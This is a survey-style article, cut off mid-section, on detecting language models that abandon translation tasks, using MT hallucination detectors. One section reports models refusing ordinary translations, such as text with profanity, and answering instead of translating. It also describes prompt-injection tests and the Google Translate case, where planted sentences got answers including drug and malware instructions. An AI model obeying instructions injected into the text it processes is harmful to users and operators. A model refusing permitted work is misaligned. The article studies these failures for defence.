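# Detecting task abandonment in deployed language models with methods from machine translation quality estimation

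## What is task abandonment, and why look to machine translation to detect it?

Task abandonment is a failure in which a language model responds to a task with text that is not an attempt at it. In an example from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023), a user asks a model to translate the English question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model replies in English that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is fluent and true, but useless to a user who needs the translation.

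Huang and colleagues made up their example to illustrate a category, but the failure also occurs in tests. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, asked several families of language models to translate plain questions, and some models answered them even though nothing in the prompt told them to. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, tested Gemma-2-2B-IT, a two-billion-parameter open model from Google released in 2024, on roughly 900 English sentences per target language. A second language model judged 19% of the Chinese outputs and 42% of the Arabic ones unfaithful to the source. These figures include wrong-language output, empty output and refusals, but also attempted translations that were unfaithful, so the rate of outright abandonment is probably lower. Results from such a small, old model are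 also a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

Machine translation researchers have spent years building detectors for output that is detached from the source text. Those detectors are an obvious starting point for identifying when a deployed model has stopped performing its task, whether that task is translation or something else.

### What counts as abandonment

The failure has no agreed name. Huang and colleagues include it under "instruction inconsistency". Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the closest published definition in *HAD*, which sorts errors in generated text into eleven types. One type, "task type inconsistency", covers output that belongs to a different type of task from the one in the instruction. Deviations within the same type of task, such as a summary that is too long or has the wrong tone, go into another category.

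The same line separates abandonment from a poor attempt. Sun and Miceli-Barone counted an output as a success if it showed signs of translating the question into the target language, however bad the translation. They counted an answer to the question as a failure in either language, whether or not it was true. "¿Cuál es la capital de Alemania?" is therefore an attempt at translating the question about France's capital, though it names the wrong country. "La capital de Francia es París" is a failure, despite being correct Spanish, because it answers the question instead of translating it.

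Human graders of translation have made a similar distinction for some time, though less cleanly. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark individual errors. Most minor errors had a weight of 1 and most major errors a weight of 5. After a pilot run, they added a "Non-translation" label that covers a whole segment and carries a weight of 25, the worst score a segment can get. Under the annotator guidelines in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), the label is only for text that is "too badly garbled or is unrelated to the source". It therefore covers both garbled attempts and outputs that don't attempt the translation, so counting non-translations doesn't measure abandonment exactly.

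Task abandonment is different from factual error. The Paris reply contains no factual error, so a fact-checker would pass it. A translator who faithfully translates a false sentence has still done the task properly, even though the result is false.

Refusals are harder to classify. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), by Vasileva and Sim of the translation company Language Weaver, describes a model that cited "strong profanity" when it declined to translate someone's irritated remark about a file that would not open. Other refusals cited threatening language or copyright. Whether a refusal is justified depends on what the operator has told the model to decline. A firm that translates customer complaints presumably wants the swearing translated. A justified refusal is not abandonment, but it can have exactly the same wording as one that is, so a detector that sees only the text can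 find refusals but cannot tell which ones are abandonment. Vasileva and Sim also collected outputs that open with "Certainly!" and then give a real translation. These are genuine attempts with overgeneration, which is extra text that nothing in the source calls for.

All of this concerns only the model's output. It can't depend on the model's motives, because the older translation systems produced sentences unrelated to the source even though they had no other task to switch to.

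### Why translation is a useful test case

Many requests to language models have no single right output. A request for a short story could be met with many different stories, and very little in a good one needs to come from the prompt. Translation is far more constrained, because a correct output has to carry the source's meaning into the language the user named. The task is also the same for every input, and the source is always available to compare with the output. An operator can therefore check for abandonment without knowing a correct translation in advance, by asking whether the two texts mean the same thing and whether the output is in the right language.

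Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, suggest that this closed-ended character may be why hallucinations (output the source does not support) are much rarer in translation than in summarisation or question answering. Because natural hallucinations are so rare, many early studies had to provoke them by corrupting the source text or the training data, and it was unclear whether a detector that worked on provoked hallucinations would work on natural ones. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, instead ran a German–English model on about 1.3 million ordinary sentences, used a range of detectors to pick out 3,415 suspicious translations, and paid professional translators to label them. Much of the later evidence on detectors is based on that dataset.

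The requirement of equal meaning is not strict, since good human translators spell out acronyms and occasionally add explanations. Other additions are errors. Vasileva and Sim found a Dutch translation in which the model had attributed a nuclear missile programme to North Korea, although the English sentence named no country. When a model abandons the task for the whole output, the result differs from the source much more than in these cases, which is one reason to expect abandonment to be easier to detect than small inventions.

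### How the systems produce text

Translation systems of both the older and the newer kind write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token it could write next, given the input and whatever it has written so far. These probabilities are a by-product of generation and cost nothing extra. The usual summary is Seq-Logprob, the average log-probability of the tokens in the output:

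Seq-Logprob = (1/L) × Σ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source, yₖ is the k-th output token and L is the length of the output. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have an average log-probability of about −0.34, using natural logarithms. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 give about −1.71, a lower value because the model assigned its output tokens low probabilities.

The older kind is the neural machine translation (NMT) model, a network trained only to translate. Most follow the encoder-decoder design of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The encoder reads the whole source and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The decoder then writes the output. Attention lets one token draw information from others. In self-attention, tokens draw on tokens in the same text, though in the decoder they can draw only on themselves and earlier ones. In cross-attention, the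 decoder draws on the encoder's vectors for the source. For each output token, the cross-attention weights form a distribution over the source tokens, so an output of m tokens and a source of n tokens yield an m × n table of weights. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) averages that table over the output tokens to get each source token's share of the model's attention across the whole translation.

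Most current language models have only a decoder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that GPT, Llama and Qwen drop both the encoder and cross-attention. The instruction, the source and the output so far form one sequence, and self-attention runs over all of it. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) describes this as handling source and target within a single module. These models therefore have no ready-made table of attention to the source. Building one requires identifying which positions in the prompt hold the source and extracting the attention weights for those positions.

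A second difference matters more for abandonment. An NMT model has its task built in. Sun and Miceli-Barone, who used the NMT model mBART-50 to prepare their test questions, remark that it has no tendency to answer questions because its developers tuned it for translation. A general language model can do many things with a question, and only the wording of the prompt indicates which one the user wants.

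Some detectors use a third kind of network, the encoder-only model, which reads text but doesn't generate it. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025) lists LaBSE as one of these. LaBSE turns a sentence into a single vector, called a sentence embedding, and is trained to place a sentence close to its translations in other languages. Two embeddings are usually compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) used the cosine between source and output as a detector, treating translations with lower values as more suspicious.

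### Kinds of hallucinated translation

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) divided naturally occurring hallucinations into detached ones, which are fluent but unconnected to the source, and oscillatory ones, which are repetitive. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins noticed that many detached outputs are still partly related to the source, so they split the class in two. Off-target output, which is in the wrong language, became prominent with multilingual systems.

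| Kind | What the output looks like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Inadequate, with words or phrases repeated by mistake | A German definition of aporia becomes "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia" |
| Strongly detached | Fluent, but the source does not support a large part of it | A complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm becomes a sentence about a hotel in Stockholm |
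| Fully detached | Fluent, and nothing in the source supports it | An invitation to open the windows and admire the view becomes "The staff were very friendly and helpful" |
| Off-target | In a language other than the one requested | An English remark in reply to a request for Vietnamese |

The 3,415 labelled translations contain 86 oscillatory, 90 strongly detached and 118 fully detached hallucinations. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins do not count translations that skip part of the source or garble a name as hallucinations. They treat a garbled name as an incorrect attempt to translate. It differs from a hallucination in the same way that a poor attempt at a task differs from abandonment.

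These kinds only partly overlap with abandonment. Fully detached output is the clearest case of it, while oscillatory output is closer to a breakdown. Off-target output may or may not be abandonment. If a user asks for the Paris question in Spanish, a faithful French version is a bad translation, but an answer in English abandons the task. A language detector would flag both without distinguishing them. The evidence is also limited because the labelled hallucinations all come from an NMT model. The detectors were therefore tested on stray hotel reviews and repeated phrases, not on output from models that answered the question. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues found that ChatGPT, in March 2023, failed differently when they slightly corrupted its input. Its hallucinations were often off-target text, overgeneration or failed attempts to translate, and none were oscillatory.

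### How to score a detector

A detector gives each output a score for how suspicious it looks and flags those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also raises more false alarms, so any figure for a detector's performance either applies to one threshold or summarises all of them.

Dale and colleagues tested LaBSE on the 3,415 translations, of which they count 323 as hallucinations (the dataset's creators count 294). With the threshold set to catch 90% of the hallucinations, 25.9% of the flagged translations really were hallucinations. The rest of the table follows by arithmetic, to within rounding:

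| | Hallucination | Not a hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 291 | 832 | 1,123 |
| Not flagged | 32 | 2,260 | 2,292 |
| Total | 323 | 3,092 | 3,415 |

Recall is the share of failures that the detector catches, here 291 of 323, or 90%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 291 of 1,123, or 26%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags, here 832 of 3,092, or 27%. But 1,044 of those 3,092 "acceptable" translations contain lesser errors, and a reviewer might want to see some of them. Precision also depends on how common the failure is. The dataset's creators deliberately included many suspicious translations, so the same detector would have much lower precision in live traffic, where failures are far rarer.

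To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. LaBSE has an AUC of 91.7% and Seq-Logprob 83.0%. This gap understates the difference in false alarms at 90% recall, where Seq-Logprob has a precision of 13.9% and raises about 1,800 false alarms, compared with LaBSE's 832. A detector with a higher AUC can also be worse at a particular threshold. ALTI, which estimates how much the source contributed to each output token, has a higher AUC than Seq-Logprob, at 84.9%, but a lower precision at 90% recall, at 12.5%. An operator who has to staff a review queue should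 therefore compare detectors at the threshold the queue will use.

Xu and colleagues made one of the few direct measurements of abandonment in the strict sense. They trained a language model to name the type of error in an output. On their task-type class, it had a recall of 87.5% and a precision of 49.3%. The class had only 40 examples, so the model caught 35 and wrongly gave the label to 36 other outputs, some of which may have had other faults. The test examples were also synthetic. GPT-4o wrote the faulty outputs on request, and the researchers checked and edited them.

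### What an operator can see

The choice of detector depends first on what the operator can access. Dale and colleagues distinguish internal detectors, which use only information from the translation model, from external detectors, which also use another model. In practice, operators are in one of three positions.

Many people who monitor a deployed model see only the prompt and the output. They can use any method that needs only that text, such as a comparison of embeddings, a language identifier, a learned quality score, or a second language model prompted to act as judge. Others also receive the probability of each output token, which some commercial interfaces return and others withhold, and can compute Seq-Logprob. Access to attention weights and internal activations generally requires running the model oneself. Wu and colleagues used such access to Gemma to find a small set of internal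 features that help to start the translation task. When they switched off such features in one late layer, the rate of unfaithful output rose by 48 percentage points.

Lack of access to model internals has already shaped the research. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues left ChatGPT out of their main analysis of natural hallucinations because their chosen detector needed internal features they could not obtain. Companies that build translation systems can lack this access too. Vasileva and Sim report that attention weights are not available at the stage where their company evaluates output, so they used a separate word-alignment tool to look for stretches of the finished translation that matched nothing in the source.

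## In what ways do language models abandon a translation task?

In March 2023, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues reported early evidence that language models fail at translation differently from NMT models. They compared ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, with M2M-100, a family of NMT models that cover 100 languages and have up to 12 billion parameters. They chose English sentences that all the systems translated acceptably, made small changes such as a misspelling, a capitalisation error or a common word added at the start, and had the systems translate them again. They counted a new translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no wording with a trusted reference translation.

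Such collapses were rare. ChatGPT's average rate was 0.06% for languages with little training data, 0.18% for those with a moderate amount and zero for those with the most. The largest M2M model had rates of 0.30%, 0.02% and zero, in the same order. ChatGPT was the only system that had a higher rate for the middle group than for the languages with the least data.

The kinds of failure differed more than the rates. The NMT models often repeated characters, while ChatGPT's failures were off-target output, overgeneration and failed attempts to translate. In one case ChatGPT replied that a sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese because it was in English. Most of ChatGPT's failures disappeared when the researchers sampled again, so the model could usually do the translation and the failures came from unlucky sampling. Failures were so rare that this description rests on few outputs,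 all from one old model, but later studies keep finding the same kinds of failure.

### Answers in place of translations

The clearest form of abandonment is to answer a question instead of translating it. Sun and Miceli-Barone took the 817 English questions in TruthfulQA, a set designed to test whether models answer truthfully, and prepared versions in German, French, Romanian and Russian. They presented each question both on its own and with an opening instruction to answer it rather than translate it. Planting instructions in a model's input this way is usually called prompt injection. They tested six model families, from a T5 model with 61 million parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion.

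They first needed a way to count the failures. BLEU, the most common automatic metric in translation research, measures how much of an output's wording also occurs in a reference translation:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single tokens that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for sequences of two, three and four consecutive tokens. BP, a penalty for short outputs, equals e^(1 − r/c) when the output's length c is below the reference's length r, and 1 otherwise.

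In Sun and Miceli-Barone's example, the reference is "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?" The table shows the number of matches for a correct translation and for an answer to the question. Punctuation marks count as separate tokens.

| | Correct translation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "What are some films still banned in Australia for offensiveness?" | "No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive." |
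| Single tokens matched | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Pairs matched | 6 of 10 | 5 of 9 |
| Sequences of three matched | 4 of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| Sequences of four matched | 2 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Penalty for shortness | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| BLEU from these counts | 44.1 | 45.5 |
| BLEU as published | 23 | 39 |

The published gap is wider than the one from these counts. BLEU scores vary with software settings, but the answer scores higher than the correct translation in both cases. This is because the answer repeats the phrase "banned in Australia for being offensive", while the correct translation uses "films" and "offensiveness", each of which breaks several matching word sequences. BLEU gives no credit for synonyms, and the score hardly changes when an output is a statement instead of a question. Answers tend to repeat the words of the question, so word overlap is a particularly poor test for this failure.

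Sun and Miceli-Barone counted the outputs that ended with a question mark to distinguish translated questions from answers. When the prompt had no worked example, Llama 2 often repeated the English question without translating it. Those outputs also ended with a question mark, so they could be detected only by a BLEU score below 10. The measure also counts blank or garbled output as an answer.

On plain questions, larger models generally did better. With the planted instruction, the GPT-3 and InstructGPT models translating from English into German and French did best at the middle sizes and much worse at 175 billion parameters. This may be because the small models lacked the ability to follow an instruction buried in the source. Factors other than size also mattered. Two later GPT-3.5 models reversed the trend, and a single worked example in the prompt brought Llama 2 close to a perfect question-mark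 score on plain questions.

Models also appeared to abandon the task more often when the source was English. On plain questions, 71% to 75% of outputs ended with a question mark when the source was English, compared with 90% to 93% when the models translated into English. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question is more distracting in the language a model handles best. Part of the gap may come from the mix of models, since the T5 families were tested only on translation from English, but Sun and Miceli-Barone report the same effect across model families.

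In a follow-up, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tested the systems in that year's WMT competition, the main annual contest in machine translation. They added attacks that present a finished translation and then set a new task. Some of these were wrapped in JSON, a common data format. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else.

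| System type | Plain question: translated / answered | Direct instruction to answer | New task after a finished translation | New task, in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 92% / 6% | 48% / 46% | 44% / 39% | 67% / 13% |
| Language models tuned for translation | 93% / 6% | 65% / 26% | 52% / 31% | 76% / 10% |
| Commercial online translators | 91% / 7% | 76% / 14% | 49% / 32% | 78% / 6% |
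| Other architectures | 62% / 6% | 40% / 22% | 18% / 30% | 25% / 13% |

General-purpose models translated plain questions as reliably as the specialised ones, but when given a direct instruction, they answered the questions instead of translating them almost half the time. Training for translation reduced that share considerably but not to zero. Systems that translated plain questions better also tended to resist attacks better, but the relationship was weak (R² = 0.14).

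The 6% rate of answers on plain questions may be unreliable, because it is almost identical for every type of system, including a group with many networks that only translate. The most likely explanation is that the judge made errors, which Miceli-Barone and Sun acknowledge it does. If so, the real rate for general-purpose models on plain questions was lower than 6%, and the 30% for other architectures under attack is also doubtful.

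The follow-up only partly confirmed the effect of English. In Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese translation, the researchers could compare attacks in English with attacks in the expected source language. General-purpose models answered 23 percentage points less often when the direct instruction was in English, but the online translators did clearly worse with English text in the JSON attacks.

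### The Google Translate case

These were laboratory tests, but a widely used product later showed the same weakness. On 12 December 2025, Google announced that it was bringing Gemini, its family of general language models, to text translation in Google Translate (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). According to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*, the aim was to handle idioms, slang and conversational language better.

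In February 2026, users found that they could get Google Translate to answer a question by adding a sentence addressed to the underlying model. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reported that the answer appeared in place of the translation. One person used the technique to obtain instructions for making drugs and malware. Google has not disclosed which model runs the service. The service named one when users asked, but a model's statement about its own identity is unreliable.

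A user who repeated the tests on 7 February got correct answers to a sum and to a question about the capital of France. When asked whether it was conscious, the system answered in about half of the attempts. Several other people could not reproduce the behaviour at all, and some found that it worked in a desktop browser but not on a phone.

The most likely explanation is that Google was serving different models to different users. jetstream.blog's *Google Translate Integrates Gemini in the US and India* reported that the first release covered only those two countries and about 20 languages, and the user who succeeded had connected through Chicago. Informal tests like these can't give a failure rate, but they do show that an operator learns little from one normal translation of a suspicious input, because the next attempt, or the next user's version of the service, may behave differently.

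Text can also contain something that looks like an instruction without anyone intending an attack. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects inputs that leading systems translate badly. One is an English text to be translated into French that begins with a bracketed correction saying the target language should be Japanese. A competent translator would translate the correction into French along with the rest. Most of the language models left out the correction and translated the remaining sentence into Japanese. Google Translate translated everything into French, though one example doesn't show that Google has fixed the weakness.

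### Comments, refusals and missing output

Models also abandon translation when nothing in the source text prompts them to. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a vocabulary benchmark for many languages, reports that models given a sentence to translate often "missed the objective" and supplied background on its subject. The benchmark therefore uses prompts that make the translation task as explicit as possible, with different wording for different models. Gemma-2b-it, for example, received the sentence followed by the label "English translation:", while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked what the sentence meant in English.

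A milder failure is to translate the text and then keep writing. *Prompting LLMs* (2025), a study of how to control the length of translations, found that models, particularly from the Llama and Gemma families, added explanations or proposed a "more accurate" second version. Telling the models to output only the translation greatly reduced the extra text. Vasileva and Sim collected similar examples of this overgeneration from commercial use.

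An operator's instructions may lead a model to refuse a translation, even when they are meant to make it more faithful. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on text written by internet users. The refusal rate rose to as much as 8% on two datasets when the prompt included translation guidelines, probably because all the guidelines told the model to preserve profanity.

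Some refusals come from a lack of ability rather than from offensive content. In an example from Zouhar and colleagues, the task is to translate "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, into Arabic. Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that it could not translate the sentence and recommended linguistic experts. Another output was a fluent Arabic question about whether the listener had seen the rabbit. The refusal is the more useful failure because the user can tell that something went wrong.

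A model can also complete only part of a translation task. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (2026) compared prompts for a single target language with prompts that request several related languages at once in a fixed format. The multi-language prompts test whether the model can coordinate languages and follow the format, as well as translate. The study lists missing outputs, wrong-language responses and repetitions of the prompt among the risks, and recommends automatic checks on the structure of the output. Checking each translation separately would not reveal that one is missing.

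### How often this happens

Language models abandon translation far less often on ordinary text than under attack. In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max each translated about four million English sentences, spread over 11 target languages. Three other language models judged the outputs, and professional linguists checked those that at least two judges had flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 failures in about 16 million translations, or roughly one in 3,000. The failure rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts under 50 characters. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones.

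The figure of one in 3,000 leaves out any failure that the judges missed, because the linguists saw only what the judges had flagged, so it is not quite a rate of abandonment. The judges checked for repetition, untranslated text, the wrong language and invented facts. Their prompts did not include a check for outputs that answered the source text instead of translating it, or for refusals. A refusal in English would still fail the language check, but a short answer in the right language might pass.

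The count also includes many failures that are not abandonment. About two thirds of the failures from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, often a neighbouring one, such as Spanish for Portuguese or Chinese for Japanese. Most of these outputs are still translations. For Qwen3-Max, 69% of failures were invented additions. In one example, the translation added that an English speaker's new television box was bought from a Chinese online shop.

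The same study reports much higher failure rates when 17 models translated the sentences behind the confirmed failures, from 33% for GPT-4o-mini to 84% for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small open model from ByteDance. These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the test included only sentences that some model had already failed on. They do suggest that certain inputs cause failures repeatedly, unlike the ChatGPT failures of 2023, most of which disappeared on a second try.

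The best evidence on newer models is the collection by Zouhar and colleagues, which includes tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model labelled 223 of its 3,456 examples as involving irrelevant output, 44 as involving refusals and three as involving instructions in the source. In one example, GPT-5.4 Mini received a classical Telugu poem about men who try to lift a bow, and wrote about a forest and mountains. Contributors could submit an example only if most of the systems shown failed on it, so these counts are not failure rates. The collection shows that models from 2026 can still produce irrelevant output and refusals, but not how often the strongest ones do so on ordinary requests.

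### Features that start a translation

If a model can translate a sentence but sometimes doesn't, an internal mechanism may determine whether it starts translating. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu and colleagues looked for this mechanism in Gemma-2-2B-IT. Their team included many of the researchers from the 16-million-translation study.

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder. At each layer, the model represents a token as a vector, in this case of 2,304 numbers, and a single number may contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a much longer list, here of 16,384 numbers, most of which are zero for any given token. Each position in the list is a feature, and features are often easier to interpret than the original numbers. The autoencoder learns by rebuilding the original vector from the list:

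a = JumpReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂a + b₂

Here h is the model's vector, a is the list of feature activations and ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The W and b terms are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero.

Wu and colleagues began with 98 English–Chinese sentence pairs. They looked at three places in each prompt: the last token of the source, the token that names the target language, and the last token of the whole prompt. They kept a feature as a candidate if it was active in at least one of those places in 60% or more of the prompts. That left 1,004 candidates, many of which could have been active for reasons unrelated to translation.

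Next they measured what each candidate does. They forced its activation to a high value, left the other features alone and recorded how the rebuilt vector changed. The change is the feature's influence vector. Because the formula for ĥ is linear, raising one feature always moves the rebuilt vector along the same line, whatever the sentence. The informative comparison is therefore between features, and the final step makes it. The researchers scaled the influence vectors to equal length and calculated how much of their total variation lies along a single direction:

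ρ = λ_max(UᵀU / n)

U holds the n influence vectors, one per row, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. Parallel vectors give a score of 1, and two vectors at right angles give 0.5. Wu and colleagues required a score above 0.95 because they reasoned that features with a shared function should push the model in the same direction. Most candidates aligned poorly with the rest of their layer, and 45 remained.

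The researchers changed the model's activations during translation to test whether the surviving features matter. Setting the highly consistent features in layer 25 to zero caused the 48-point rise in unfaithful output, while doing the same to features with low consistency had almost no effect. Doubling a feature reduced unfaithful output. The table shows the result for one feature in layer 12.

| Target language | Hallucination rate, unchanged model | With the feature doubled |
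|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.15% | 10.42% |
| Japanese | 30.76% | 17.89% |
| Russian | 29.46% | 16.37% |
| Arabic | 42.48% | 29.47% |

The failures that doubling the feature repaired include conversational replies, elaborations on the topic of the sentence and continuations of the source text, all of which are plain cases of abandonment. The model also began more often with a label such as "Translation:". For Arabic, the share of outputs with such a label rose from 46.4% to 77.1%. A translation is the natural continuation of the label, but the label is itself a small piece of overgeneration that an operator would have to remove.

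These results support the idea that starting a translation is partly separable from doing it well. The feature was found using Chinese alone, yet it helped with three other languages, so it is unlikely to encode Chinese vocabulary or grammar. ChatGPT's behaviour on a second try and Llama 2's after one worked example are also consistent with this idea, since neither model learned any more of the language in between.

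The evidence for a separate mechanism is not conclusive. When the researchers doubled the feature, average translation quality, as measured by the learned metric COMET, also rose, from 73.6 to 78.0 for Chinese. This could mean that the translations improved, or just that fewer outputs were not translations at all. Comparing only sentences that the unchanged model already translated would help to separate the two explanations. The result for layer 25 is also hard to interpret because Gemma-2-2B-IT has 26 layers, and features so near the end act almost directly on the choice of the next token. Switching them off might damage the output in ways unrelated to recognising the task.

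Wu and colleagues considered direct intervention impractical for deployed systems, so they used the features to choose training data. From 100,000 sentence pairs, they selected 20,000 that had good reference translations but activated the features least, and trained Gemma-2-2B-IT on them. Its hallucination rate fell to 0.90%, compared with 3.62% after training on 20,000 random pairs. Training on the random pairs also removed most of the failures, so an operator with translation data can prevent many of them without examining the model's internals.

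The small model's features also helped to choose training data for its larger relative, Gemma-2-9B-IT. Training on 50,000 selected pairs cut the larger model's rate from 12.50% to 0.60%, compared with 4.21% for a random selection. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the same method gave 0.30%, no better than the 0.20% from random data, though rates that low left little room for improvement. A monitor based on such features would probably need a new search for each model family.

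## How can a model's probabilities and attention show that it has ignored the source?

Token probabilities and attention weights are easier to obtain than the features that Wu and colleagues found in Gemma, because a model computes them for every token it writes. Researchers designed most internal detectors for NMT models, whose cross-attention shows directly, though imperfectly, how the decoder used the source.

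### Token probabilities

The simplest internal detector is Seq-Logprob, the average log-probability of the output tokens. A model that is no longer using the source has less information for choosing each token, so it should usually assign lower probabilities to the tokens it outputs.

A model's probabilities don't always fall when it ignores the source, because each one also depends on the output so far. Once an output begins "The staff were very friendly and", the word "helpful" is likely whatever the source was. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, inspected translations by hand and found that faithful translations with rare words could have low scores, while hallucinations made of common words could have high ones. The same weakness probably applies to task abandonment. If a model abandons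 its task to answer a question about France's capital, "Paris" is a very probable next word once the answer has begun.

Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested several refinements of Seq-Logprob. One uses the probabilities of all the tokens that the model could have written, not just the one it chose:

Softmax entropy = −(1/L) × Σₖ Σᵥ Pₖ(v) log Pₖ(v)

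Here Pₖ(v) is the probability of vocabulary token v at step k, and L is the length of the output. Suppose the model writes a token with probability 0.5. If one alternative has the other 0.5, the entropy at that step is 0.69. If 1,000 alternatives share that 0.5 equally, the entropy is 4.15. Seq-Logprob is the same in both cases, although the model is much less certain in the second.

Another refinement is the standard deviation of the token log-probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same Seq-Logprob (−1.20) as two tokens with probabilities of 0.3, but their standard deviation is 1.10 instead of zero. In a real Estonian–English example from Fomicheva and colleagues, professional translators rated one output 62 out of 100 and another 1, although their Seq-Logprobs were almost the same (−0.50 and −0.48). In the bad translation, very high probabilities for common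 function words offset low ones for the content words.

The remaining refinements use dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Developers normally use it only in training. Fomicheva and colleagues left it on during translation, so that each run used a slightly different version of the model, and averaged Seq-Logprob over 30 runs:

D-TP = (1/N) × Σₙ Seq-Logprob(θₙ)

D-TP scores the existing translation in each of N runs, where θₙ stands for the model's parameters in run n. Each run leaves out some parts of the network, so a score that depends on a few fragile parts should fall when some of them are missing. A related measure, D-Lex-Sim, uses the altered models to write new translations and calculates how similar they are to each other, which takes longer.

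One Estonian sentence about fishing in Lake Tanganyika shows why this can work. The unaltered model translated it as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri". With dropout, the silver thread became a silver bullet in one version and a "silver greed" in another, and the candle became a penny or a carpenter. A fourth version was about a puzzle, a chicken's gavel and a coffin. For a sentence that the model translated well, the versions differed only in details, such as "split" instead of "gap".

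The table shows how strongly these measures correlated with human ratings of translation quality, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The sign is reversed for measures where a high value indicates a poor translation.

| Measure | Romanian–English | Estonian–English | Nepali–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
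| Standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| D-TP | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| D-Lex-Sim | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

Averaging over dropout runs (D-TP) improved on plain Seq-Logprob for every language pair. The English–German figures are low partly because nearly all of those translations were good, which left little variation to predict. Fomicheva and colleagues also compared text similar to the training data with text unlike it. Average Seq-Logprob hardly changed, from −0.440 to −0.445, while D-TP fell from −0.592 to −0.685. Plain probabilities may therefore be a poor way to detect when live traffic starts to differ from a model's training data.

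These correlations cover the whole range of quality, from perfect translations to useless ones. A measure can rank ordinary translations well and still miss fluent hallucinations, so the correlations don't show which measure detects hallucinations best.

### Attention entropy and why it falls short

Probabilities show how sure the model was, but not what it drew on. Cross-attention is a more direct place to look for neglect of the source. Fomicheva and colleagues measured how widely the decoder spread its attention at each step:

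Attention entropy = −(1/m) × Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ log αᵢⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from output token i to source token j, and m is the number of output tokens. The idea was that widely spread attention indicates an uncertain model and a poor translation. The measure did worse than the probabilities. When it was averaged over all parts of the model, its correlation with human ratings was 0.38 for Estonian–English.

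Fomicheva and colleagues offer two reasons. Words in different languages don't match one to one, so a good translation may need widely spread attention. A transformer also has many attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights within each layer, and they serve different functions. Choosing the single best head raised the correlation to 0.42, but finding that head requires translations that people have already rated.

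Attention entropy can also be the same for a hallucination and a correct translation, which is a more serious problem for detecting hallucinations. If the source and output have five tokens each, a word-for-word translation might have each output token put all its attention on a different source token. In a hallucination, all five might put it on the final full stop. Attention entropy is zero in both cases because attention is perfectly focused at every step. The two patterns differ only when attention is averaged over the output. Each source token then gets a share of 0.20 in the translation, while the full stop gets all the attention in the hallucination.

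### The optimal-transport detector

The optimal-transport detector of Guerreiro and colleagues starts from that average. It takes the cross-attention weights in the last decoder layer, averages them over the heads, and then averages over the output tokens:

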